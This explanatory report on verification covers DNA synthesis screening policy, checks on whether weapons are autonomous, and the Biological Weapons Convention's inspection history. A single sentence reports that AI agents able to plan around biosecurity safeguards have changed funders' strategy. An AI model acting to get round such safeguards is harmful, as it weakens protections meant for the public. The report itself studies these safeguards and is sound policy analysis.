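The third part of the voluntary layer is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss-based organisation. It offers suppliers the Common Mechanism, the open-source screening tool that Wheeler described, and runs a consortium on screening standards. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop the tool, and IBBIS keeps it in Switzerland so that companies need not feel they are installing a foreign government's software.

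IBBIS also maps the world's suppliers and knows of more than 700. Only 69 of them have screening that can be identified from public information. The true number is surely higher, since a company may screen without advertising it. The 69 also include some of the biggest sellers. Still, the industry is far from the goal that Joshua and colleagues set for 2030, which is for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Even if the industry reached it, up to 140 of the 700 would not be screening.

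*Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, defended the voluntary approach, arguing that regulations take years to write and are hard to change when technology moves. American officials have since had to revise their guidance often, which supports the second point. But a law can require suppliers to screen and leave the list and the test to an agency that updates them, as both NSTM-6 and the Senate bill do.

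### How a supplier that doesn't screen can undercut the rest

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Software can clear most orders, she explained, but a near match takes up a highly paid employee's time.

As an invented but plausible example, suppose the software flags 1 percent of orders, each flag takes an expert half an hour to resolve, and the expert's time costs $100 an hour. The reviews then cost an average of 50 cents per order. That is 0.5 percent of a $100 order, which few customers would notice. If the price of the same gene falls to $20, the share rises to 2.5 percent, enough to matter to a company with thin margins.

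The burden on flagged orders is a bigger problem than the average cost. The software flags one order in a hundred, and for each of these the supplier spends $50 and the customer may wait days and have to send documents. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses will be flagged repeatedly, which gives it a strong reason to try a supplier that doesn't screen. Such suppliers therefore have their greatest competitive advantage in the orders that most need checking. Most of the customers they gain this way will be honest scientists in a hurry, which makes a malicious buyer among them harder to notice.

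Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, since everyone benefits from the responsible companies' spending, including rivals that spend nothing. Twist and Ginkgo therefore want a law that binds all their American competitors, so that screening no longer puts them at a disadvantage. NSTM-6 only partly achieves this. A supplier that sells solely to private customers gains nothing by joining, and the policy doesn't affect foreign suppliers that never deal with American grant recipients.

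A worldwide rule would add most by covering companies that no national rule now covers, and by removing the cheaper and quicker option of ordering from suppliers that don't screen. It would change little about how the large suppliers treat their customers, because they already screen.

### Making access to big markets conditional

Mehta and Hopkins favour using the size of the American market. American buyers account for about 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so a foreign supplier that wanted their business would have to meet American standards. They think a domestic rule could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide, without any diplomacy.

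That estimate assumes a rule for the whole American market, but NSTM-6 covers only the federally funded part. If federal money paid for half of American purchases, the policy would directly cover 15 to 20 percent of purchases worldwide. The federal share may be less than half, because drug companies and their contractors are among the main buyers.

Screening half of all DNA orders would probably remove less than half the risk, because malicious buyers have good reason to choose suppliers that don't screen.

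Whether the effect spreads to other customers depends on how suppliers organise their work. Running every order through the same software is cheap and probably simpler than keeping two systems. Human review is expensive, so a supplier could reserve it for customers whose governments require it. Regulators could prevent this by certifying only companies that screen all their customers. NSTM-6 does not include this condition, and adding it would extend the policy's reach more than almost any other change. Congress would not need to vote on it if the White House can impose it as a term of certification.

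Restricting market access is still the fastest available way to get DNA suppliers to screen orders. The EU's proposal would make this considerably more effective, because a supplier shut out of both Europe and federally funded American laboratories would lose many of its best customers. Market restrictions work poorly on companies that sell only in their own country, and China and India may have many such companies.

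### One standard, many laws

Governments could also write the same technical standard into their own laws. A country new to DNA screening could require its suppliers to meet ISO 20688-2 without having to draft its own definition or test, and a supplier certified in one country could use the same certificate in another. Mehta and Hopkins add that a rule based on an international standard is easier to defend under world trade law, where members may challenge technical requirements as disguised protectionism.

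The ISO series puts its screening provisions in ISO 20688-2, which covers pieces of DNA longer than about 250 letters. The American policy, NSTM-6, starts at 50 letters. A law that only cited ISO 20688-2 would therefore be weaker than the American policy until ISO revised the text, which would require agreement among national bodies with different interests.

Zakaria and colleagues worry instead that small suppliers in poorer countries may give up on a standard that assumes the most advanced methods. They would let companies begin with basic sequence checks, a verified customer address and institutional email, and a record of each order, then add harder checks over time. This is sensible as long as the first step is compulsory. Otherwise, companies that don't screen orders could still undercut those that do.

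Two of the four people recommending this are employed by IBBIS and SecureDNA, which develop screening systems, so they have some stake in it. Their practical point is still sound. In IBBIS interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few governments had clear regulations. Even with good software, a supplier there that finds a worrying order may have no official to report it to.

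### A treaty, or a decision under the BWC

Only an agreement between governments could oblige a state to regulate suppliers that never sell abroad. Governments could start with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), whose Article IV requires each party to take the measures needed to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons. At a review conference, the parties could declare that they understand those measures to include DNA screening. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 already obliges all states to control materials that private groups could use for such weapons, but it doesn't mention DNA synthesis.

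Any party could block such a declaration, because review conferences work by consensus. It would also say nothing useful about matches, flags or records unless it pointed to a standard kept elsewhere. But it would cost governments little to accept. Private buyers of dangerous DNA threaten all of them, and checking a commercial order exposes no military secret. (It would do nothing about a state's own secret programme, which can make its DNA in-house.)

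A new treaty could go further by giving suppliers in different countries a lawful way to warn one another about customers they have refused. Today they often have no such way, and Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China makes these exchanges harder. But countries would have to spend years negotiating definitions that biologists have not settled, and the technology might change again in the meantime.

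Talks between the United States and China would be quicker. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda of their AI talks, because neither country has a strong reason to oppose it and compliance is fairly easy to check. American officials could get some evidence of compliance by checking whether Chinese suppliers refuse test orders, without entering a Chinese laboratory. If both governments then made screening compulsory, their rules would cover a large part of the industry, and suppliers elsewhere would have fewer excuses not to screen.

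The most likely path combines these routes. The United States and the EU would set conditions for their own markets, ISO would supply wording that others could copy, and a BWC declaration would follow once enough countries had their own rules. Waiting for that declaration would give up protection that national laws could provide now. *Zakaria and colleagues* suggest the OECD and the World Health Organization as neutral conveners, which could help with countries that would rather not copy US rules.

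### The case against compulsory screening

Cost is the easiest objection to screening to answer. Zakaria and colleagues report that studies for Britain and the EU found the benefits of screening to be well above its costs. Zakaria led the EU study, and any such calculation depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. But if screening does cost about 50 cents an order, an attack does not have to be likely for the benefits to exceed the costs.

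Delay bothers scientists more, because a week's wait for a gene can hold up an experiment. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who supports NSTM-6, expects it to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers, 王 reports. Suppliers could reduce the delay by checking an institution once and keeping the result on file, so that a known virology laboratory does not have to prove its legitimacy with every order.

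Ensuring that legitimate customers can still buy DNA is harder. An established university can quickly provide the name of a biosafety officer and a list of publications. A new institute in a country without biosafety rules may have neither, and a cautious supplier may find it cheaper to turn such customers away than to investigate them. A worldwide rule that copied American paperwork would make this worse, because refused customers would have no other supplier to turn to. The rule would have to allow other evidence, such as a reference from a known laboratory, and let customers appeal.

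Someone also has to pay to keep the software current. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* suggests that India could sell this upkeep cheaply to laboratories across the Global South. Nearly all the companies that screen orders for suppliers are American, and Mehta and Hopkins want tax incentives and export credits to help them grow. Other governments might reasonably see a worldwide rule on those terms as a way to promote American exports. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that heavy requirements could entrench the largest suppliers, which can best afford to comply.

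Rules on new sales can't cover benchtop machines that have already been sold. Gronvall points out that NSTM-6 applies to newly made synthesisers, while many are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them. A compulsory buy-back would be expensive, though a government could start by registering the machines and restricting the supplies they need. Joshua and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

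Gronvall also objects that people can obtain and alter DNA without ordering it from a synthesis company, so even a perfect screening rule would leave other sources open. This is true, and a good argument against relying on screening alone. It is a weaker argument against requiring screening, since those other sources usually demand either more skill or access to biological material that laws already control. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

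Joshua and colleagues, who fund the campaign, say that new ways of assembling genomes and AI agents that can plan around safeguards have forced them to change their strategy in the past six months. They are prepared to put their money elsewhere if screening becomes less robust than they had hoped. A government that writes a rule now should therefore expect to revise it within a few years, and a treaty that specified today's methods would become outdated.

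## How could anyone verify that a weapon is not autonomous?

If a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one differ only in their software, inspectors cannot tell them apart by looking. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the difference can be just a setting. Even if inspectors read all the code and found no autonomous mode, the owner could install one after they left.

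Inspectors have dealt with lookalike weapons before. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Inspectors had equipment that could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. Thirty Americans also lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is no comparable physical measurement for AI.

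### How the wording changes the inspector's task

A ban on a physical type of weapon is the easiest to check. If states banned all armed vehicles without a crew, inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings. But in *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) points out that about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. A narrower ban could cover armed vehicles that have neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator, since these are almost certainly autonomous, but a manufacturer could evade it by fitting a radio.

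Verifying a ban on a capability requires proof that the capability is absent. Paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements describes what a weapon "is capable of", so under a ban based on that wording, a government would have to show that its drones have no autonomous mode anywhere in their software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, call this "virtually impossible" and think armed forces would find the attempt far too intrusive.

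A ban on use applies to what people did in a particular attack, which can leave a record. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, therefore suggests requiring an accountable person to decide on each use of force and checking that they did. The government that carried out the attack would have to produce evidence of the decision, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove that no hidden program exists.

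### One attack, from the console to the inquiry

Gubrud and Altmann's proposal depends on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of a common hash function that reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters.

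Suppose an operator controls an armed aircraft from a console 80 kilometres away. The operator and the commander each have a physical key that carries a code for their identity, and the aircraft's weapons will not work without both keys. The attack then goes as follows:

1. At 14:03:20 the operator marks a truck on the screen, and at 14:03:41 presses the button to fire. The console records the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the two identities.
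2. The console computes a hash of this record. A device called a glass box, whose hardware and software are open for anyone to examine, stores the hash together with the time of the command.
3. At 14:03:42 the missile leaves. A second glass box, on the aircraft, detects the launch and stores its time with a hash of the aircraft's own data.
4. The console sends its hash and time to the aircraft's glass box, which shows that the two were in contact.
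5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation later collect the hashes, either on a visit or through a secure channel. The government keeps the video and everything else.

Five months later, another government alleges that the aircraft chose the truck by itself. The organisation asks for the original record and computes its hash again. If the result matches the stored one, nobody has altered the record since the attack. The inspectors can then watch the video and check that the command came before the launch.

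Forging a different record to fit the stored hash is not realistic. A 64-character hash of this kind has 2^256, or about 10^77, possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion forgeries every second would need more than 10^51 years to try that many. But mathematicians have found weaknesses in some older hash functions, so the organisation would need the right to change the method.

The scheme protects most military secrets because the video stays with the government until the fighting has moved on. If the organisation's database leaked, the stored times would show how many attacks each console had ordered and when, so Altmann's claim that a leak would give an enemy nothing useful is slightly too optimistic.

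The record would also help show whether an approval involved any judgement, which the definition leaves open. In this example, the operator had 21 seconds between marking the truck and firing. If hundreds of records showed two seconds each, investigators would have good reason to think that people were merely approving the machine's choices.

### What a sealed record cannot show

A matching hash proves that a record has not changed, but not that it was true when it was made. A government could generate a false video of an operator, though it would need to have the video ready at the moment of the attack or tamper with the glass box's clock. It could more easily have a real officer press the button whenever the software recommends an attack. The record would then be authentic, and the attack would break the treaty only if the treaty set a minimum amount of time and information that an operator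 must have.

Random checks could uncover this practice. If 20 of 1,000 recorded attacks had no genuine human decision behind them, and inspectors opened 100 records at random, they would have an 88 percent chance of opening at least one of the 20. They would still have to recognise the violation.

Random checks cannot find an attack that left no hash. An unregistered drone has no glass box, so investigators would have to start from the wreckage and identify the owner, who could deny involvement. Altmann suggests detecting autonomy by watching for reactions too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

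Loitering munitions are especially hard to verify because they destroy themselves when they attack. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. The weapon would then provide no independent evidence, and the method fails if the enemy jams the link. Paragraph 25 does not cover a drone that follows a chosen vehicle after losing contact, but such a drone could not confirm a link at the moment of impact. The treaty would have to require that confirmation when the operator chooses the target rather than at impact.

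An unused autonomous mode does not show up in the records. A government could keep perfect records for ten years, then switch the mode on across its whole fleet on the first day of a major war. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, as saying that effective verification should reveal a significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Records that inspectors open months after an attack do not meet that standard in a short war and are better suited to holding commanders responsible.

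Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks. This is plausible for large aircraft, but Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn, and every drone would need a tamper-resistant box. The scheme is also still a concept. Altmann wants engineers to test it in simulations and systematically study how governments might cheat. Governments have shown little interest so far, and they dropped even the word "traceability" from the 2026 elements. They could still begin without a treaty by voluntarily depositing hashes with an intermediary that both sides trust.

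### Other ways to check

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival may learn | Has any state accepted something similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the firing software | A route by which hidden software could order an attack | How the firing system works, and perhaps how to hack it | Missile inspections, but not inspections of weapon code |
| Exchanging legal reviews | What uses a government has approved | Error rates and operating limits, unless the owner removes them | Some states favour voluntary sharing |
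| Observing trials | Autonomous behaviour that the owner displays, or large test programmes | Tactics, speed and numbers | Yes, observation of military exercises in Europe |
| Examining recovered weapons | A missing radio link, or a list of targets in the software | Little that the enemy cannot learn from the same wreck | It needs no consent from the weapon's owner |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret programmes and orders to use a hidden mode | Whatever else the source knows | States have long used intelligence to monitor treaties |

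Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect a weapon's software without reading all of it. The owner would divide the weapon's computer into open zones, which inspectors can read, and closed zones, which they assume may contain AI. The firing system would be in an open zone, and inspectors would trace the firing command back to its source. If the command could come from a closed zone, the weapon would fail the inspection. A short program between the zones could let a navigation system in a closed zone pass on coordinates but block any order to fire.

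This is better than reading every line, because inspectors may be able to understand a short program even when nobody can interpret the image-recognition software next to it. But the firing system cannot distinguish a radio order sent by a person from one sent by a computer, so the inspectors would need to examine the console too. Existing weapons are also too interconnected to divide neatly, so armies would have to redesign them.

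To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the code they find on the next visit. Mittelsteadt suggests a device on the weapon that broadcasts a fresh hash from time to time. However, every routine software update would change the hash and require another inspection. Ukrainian researchers quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) say that Russia can modify its drones again after two or three months, a pace no inspectorate could easily match in wartime.

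Checking for AI chips exposes less of the software but is also less conclusive. Kallenborn considers the lack of such a chip strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. That caution is justified, especially for a munition that only has to match a radar signal. Finding a chip also proves little. UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, an operator guides Russia's Lancet munition in real time, but Russia is trying to add autonomous functions to it with Nvidia Jetson modules.

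Legal reviews and observed trials mainly help build trust between governments that intend to comply. Others can learn from a review that a government has approved a weapon only for use against ships, but not what software the weapon now runs. At a trial, the owner can leave the autonomous mode off. The European precedents cover hardware. Under the Vienna Document, which is still in force, states exchange photographs of their weapons and details such as a tank's gun calibre, and they observe one another's exercises.

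Gubrud and Altmann make a stronger argument for watching test programmes. They argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in its autonomous mode, which a government could hardly hide. This was more convincing in 2013 than it is now, because Russia and Ukraine have been testing such weapons in combat without inviting observers.

### What a wrecked drone can reveal

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Ukrainian air defence officials had detected no radio traffic from the drone or the others in its group. Its computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read its terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack, which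 included propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the lack of antennas for remote control was a further sign of autonomy.

This is much better evidence than the world had about the drone attack in Libya that a UN panel described in 2021. Several independent signs support the same conclusion, and the code shows what the drone was programmed to find. But the evidence does not settle whether the attack would count as autonomous under paragraph 25. Operators had sent the drone towards that particular petrol station, and the software chose where to strike within it, so Russia could argue that people had already determined a specific target. Assessing that argument would require the orders the crew received before launch, which the wreckage does not contain.

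CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia's V2U drone is probably fully autonomous, partly because recovered examples lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* says operators can take over the same model through a mobile-phone SIM card. The two accounts may describe different versions, so a finding about one recovered drone may not hold for another.

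Russia also had little reason to hide the autonomous mode, since no treaty forbade it. A ban would give violators a motive to encrypt the software, make the computer erase itself or add a dummy antenna. Kallenborn accepts these limits and recommends combining evidence from wreckage with sensor data on how drones react, intercepted orders, training manuals and military doctrine.

An independent laboratory's findings would also be more persuasive than those of a country at war. Ukraine has an interest in accusing Russia, and it uses autonomous weapons itself. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. A treaty organisation could examine weapons from both sides if the armies that recovered them handed them over with a reliable account of where they had been.

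### What carries over from plans to verify AI agreements

Researchers have put much more work into verifying limits on the largest AI models than limits on autonomous weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses counting the chips in data centres, installing cameras there and restricting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of checks, including security features inside chips and separate devices that monitor network traffic or power use.

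These methods suit projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. For example, 5,000 chips running for 90 days add up to 10.8 million chip-hours. A thousand drones flying for an hour each use 1,000 chip-hours on much weaker processors, which is less than the measurement error of a data centre's power meter. Training a program to recognise vehicles may not take a large cluster either. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

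Tracking the processors would be just as hard. Versions of the Jetson Orin, the module in the Zaporizhzhia drone, start at $249 and are outside the US export controls that cover data-centre chips. Nvidia says it doesn't sell them in Russia but cannot track them after a sale. Students and robotics companies also use them, and they are easy to buy second-hand.

The methods that transfer best rely on people. Both reports recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, and Baker and colleagues add national intelligence. An army that planned to use an autonomous mode widely would have to tell programmers, commanders and instructors, any of whom might reveal it. These checks need no new technology, but they are less likely to work if only a small, loyal unit knows about the mode. In a dictatorship, a potential whistleblower may also have nobody safe to tell. Gubrud and Altmann would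 legally require soldiers and citizens to report violations, which would help mostly in countries with independent courts.

A more ambitious idea is to build the restriction into the weapon. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider adding a secure processor to a drone's computer that would prove to other states that the drone requires a human decision, or even enforce that requirement. They call the idea "quite speculative". Nobody has shown how to turn an arms-control promise into a rule that a chip can check, or how to stop the owner from replacing the chip with an unrestricted one when war begins. A processor may be unable to detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs.

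### Is an unverifiable ban worse than none?

The main argument against an unverifiable ban is that fear of secret cheating can spread and lead even governments that meant to comply to keep a hidden stock of autonomous weapons. The treaty then gives its members false confidence. According to Altmann, the US National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, judged arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but wanted work on technical solutions. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting treaties they disliked for other reasons.

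Gubrud and Altmann reply that states regularly respect several weapons bans that have no compliance measures, such as the bans on bullets that expand in the body, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have some reporting duties, but campaign groups do much of the checking through a monitoring project. AMC Insights (2026) argues that the ban on cluster munitions has damaged the reputations of those who use them.

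Most of these bans, however, concern weapons that gave armies little advantage, such as expanding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) find that the success of arms control depends partly on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people think it is. Autonomy has much more military value than undetectable fragments, so the temptation to cheat would be greater. AMC Insights itself observes that the most durable verification systems arose where rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating.

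How much a state risks by joining depends on how quickly it could respond to a violation. Because autonomy is largely software, an army that caught its enemy cheating might be able to turn on the same function in its own drones within days. That makes an unverified ban on use less dangerous than an unverified promise to destroy missiles, which take years to replace. But the army could respond quickly only if it had already developed and tested the software. If the treaty also banned development, states that complied would not have that software, so the treaty would need much stronger checks than anyone can now offer. Allowing development would make the treaty safer to join, but its members would keep autonomous weapons almost ready for use.

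## How could anyone verify that a state is not making prohibited biological agents?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons from the development stage onwards, but it gives nobody the right to inspect laboratories. Some experts on the treaty now doubt that true verification is possible, because the equipment and processes that make a medicine can also make a weapon (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

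### A vaccine plant under suspicion

Suppose a state institute makes an anthrax vaccine for cattle. Satellite images show a new building with heavy ventilation, and a public tender shows that the institute has bought a 2,000-litre fermenter, a steel tank for growing bacteria. A neighbouring country accuses the institute of making anthrax for weapons.

Everything the neighbour has seen is also consistent with making a vaccine. The institute grows a weakened strain of the bacterium in the tank, and the ventilation protects its staff. It also needs a dangerous strain to test whether vaccinated animals survive exposure to the disease. Inspectors would have to look for smaller differences between vaccine work and weapons work.

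| What inspectors find | Innocent explanation | What would point to weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A large fermenter | Vaccine production | Traces of the dangerous strain inside it |
| A dangerous strain in the freezer | Testing the vaccine on animals | Far more of it than the tests use |
| More nutrient medium than the vaccine needs | Failed batches or other products | No record of where the rest went |
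| Experiments with airborne bacteria | Testing protection against inhaled anthrax | Tests of how the bacteria spread, with no vaccine involved |
| Money from the army | Vaccines for soldiers or army animals | Joint work with munitions engineers |

Inspectors could start with the institute's accounts. If the institute sold three million doses last year and each batch yields 500,000, it needed six batches. If it bought enough growth medium for 20, it should be able to show inspectors the spoiled batches, the waste records or the unopened drums.

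Swabs from the fermenter would also help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose analysts initially see a 5 percent chance of a weapons programme. If there is one, the swabs have a 50 percent chance of revealing the dangerous strain, since staff may have cleaned the tank before the visit. If the institute is honest, the chance is 2 percent, because the strain might have spread by accident from the testing laboratory. With these invented figures, a positive result raises the analysts' estimate from 5 to about 57 percent, while a negative one lowers it only to 2.6 percent. A second, independent finding as strong as the first positive result would raise the estimate from 57 to 97 percent. Inspectors therefore need several kinds of evidence, and a visit that finds nothing cannot rule out a weapons programme.

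### The Soviet Union's hidden programme

Negotiators left inspections out of the BWC because the Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory and the US government thought biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet government signed the treaty in 1972. Over the next few years it built up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

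In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his team could not investigate in the city until 1992. They worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The team traced the outbreak to the laboratory without having access to it, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

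Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that seemed excessive for the stated purposes, but their hosts denied any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. The visitors saw civilian sites but never the military laboratories, so outsiders have not been able to confirm that the military part ended.

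### What inspectors found in Iraq, and what they missed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq far wider powers than any arms treaty does. They could go anywhere, take samples and demand documents. Even so, it took them four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons.

UN inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main production plant, in 1991. The Iraqis said that it made animal feed, and the inspectors could not prove otherwise from the equipment. The decisive evidence came from foreign companies' sales records. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrient medium in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was enough for roughly 195 years, and the medium spoils long before that. It had also arrived in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small packs. The inspectors could not trace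 about 17 tonnes of it.

In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also emerged that a plant in Baghdad built to make foot-and-mouth vaccine had produced botulinum toxin.

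The inspectors found it harder to establish that the weapons were gone, because Iraq had secretly destroyed them, probably in 1991, without keeping records that could prove it. The American and British governments treated the gaps in Iraq's accounts as signs of hidden stocks and invaded in 2003, but the search that followed found none. Unaccounted-for growth medium had been a good reason to keep asking questions in 1995, but the gaps in Iraq's records were weak evidence that it still had weapons in 2003.

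### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991, the BWC's members asked a group of government experts to study possible verification measures, and by 1993 the experts had assessed 21. Some could be done from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, collecting declarations and studying satellite images. Others, such as interviews, audits, sampling and permanent monitoring, required access to a site. The experts concluded that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but that combinations could be useful.

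Diplomats in the Ad Hoc Group then spent more than six years drafting a binding protocol. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each state to send a declaration to a new organisation within 60 days of the protocol taking effect, but states had not yet agreed on the deadline or the organisation. A year later, the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1998) was discussing visits that states would accept voluntarily. At one session, 12 of the group's 29 meetings dealt with compliance measures, three with definitions and two with confidentiality. The *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1999) includes proposals, then still under consideration, for lists of agents and toxins, which the convention itself does not have.

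In spring 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise. States would have to declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. The new organisation would visit some of these at random, and members could request an investigation if they suspected a violation.

The United States rejected the text in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, who could leave a weapons site off the list or clean it before a visit. They also thought that visitors might learn secrets about American biodefence and the drug industry, and that other states would use the protocol to attack export controls. Weeks later, journalists revealed secret biodefence projects of the kind Washington did not want inspectors to see, including one that had involved building a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

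Supporters replied that checks do not have to be perfect to deter. Suppose a government hides weapons work at one of its 40 declared sites, and inspectors visit four sites each year. If a visit to that site has a one-in-four chance of revealing the work, the chance of detection is 2.5 percent a year, or about 22 percent over ten years. The government could avoid the visits by hiding the work at an undeclared site, but if a spy or defector revealed that site, its existence would itself expose a breach. In either case, the government would need a convincing cover story, false records and staff who kept to them for years.

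The Americans were right that the protocol could not have reliably verified compliance, and a clean visit might have given a violator a useful alibi. But they compared it with reliable verification, which nobody was offering, when the practical alternative was no inspections. A 22 percent risk would probably not have stopped the Soviet Union, but it might have mattered to a government that saw biological weapons as useful rather than essential.

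The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended its work, although some delegates wanted to continue, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). CBW Events is a reporting service run by Richard Guthrie, an analyst who covers the treaty's meetings.

### Declarations, complaints and investigations of use

BWC members are supposed to submit a declaration each year covering matters such as their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. CBW Events reports that 117 states had submitted one in 2025 by 9 December. That number was a record for the sixth year in a row, but still only 62 percent of the 189 members.

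Nobody checks whether the declarations are true. The Soviet Union submitted them in the late 1980s while hiding its weapons work. The treaty's support unit has four full-time staff, one of them in a post that was funded only until 2027, according to the BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). By comparison, the organisation that inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention employs about 500 people.

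A state that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V of the BWC. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused an American aircraft of spreading a crop pest, and Russia did so in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. In both cases the members met but did not agree on a finding. These meetings let the accused government answer in public, but they give members no power to make it open a laboratory.

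Article VI lets a state complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, again over Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed inquiry, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The inquiry would have served what Fluegel describes as a Russian disinformation campaign, so its defeat did little harm. But a well-founded complaint could also fail, because any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

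The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate if a member state reports that someone has used chemical or biological weapons. This avoids the Security Council veto, but it does not apply to the suspected vaccine plant, because nobody claims that anthrax has been used. The experts also need the host's permission to enter. In 2013 a team arrived in Syria about five months after the government requested a chemical weapons investigation, and much biological evidence could be gone after such a delay.

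In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked the Secretary-General to review the 1989 and 1990 rules for these investigations, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules predate modern DNA sequencing, so there is a good case for updating them. But a review would let governments that dislike independent investigations seek new limits on them, so other states have reason to be wary of reopening the core rules.

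### Twenty-one years later

At a review conference in December 2022, the BWC's members created a working group to strengthen the treaty, and verification was one of its seven topics. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said the main goal had been "to break a 21-year-old deadlock", according to a United Nations transcript. The American government welcomed the group as a step forward in a statement that EIN Presswire reposted as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*.

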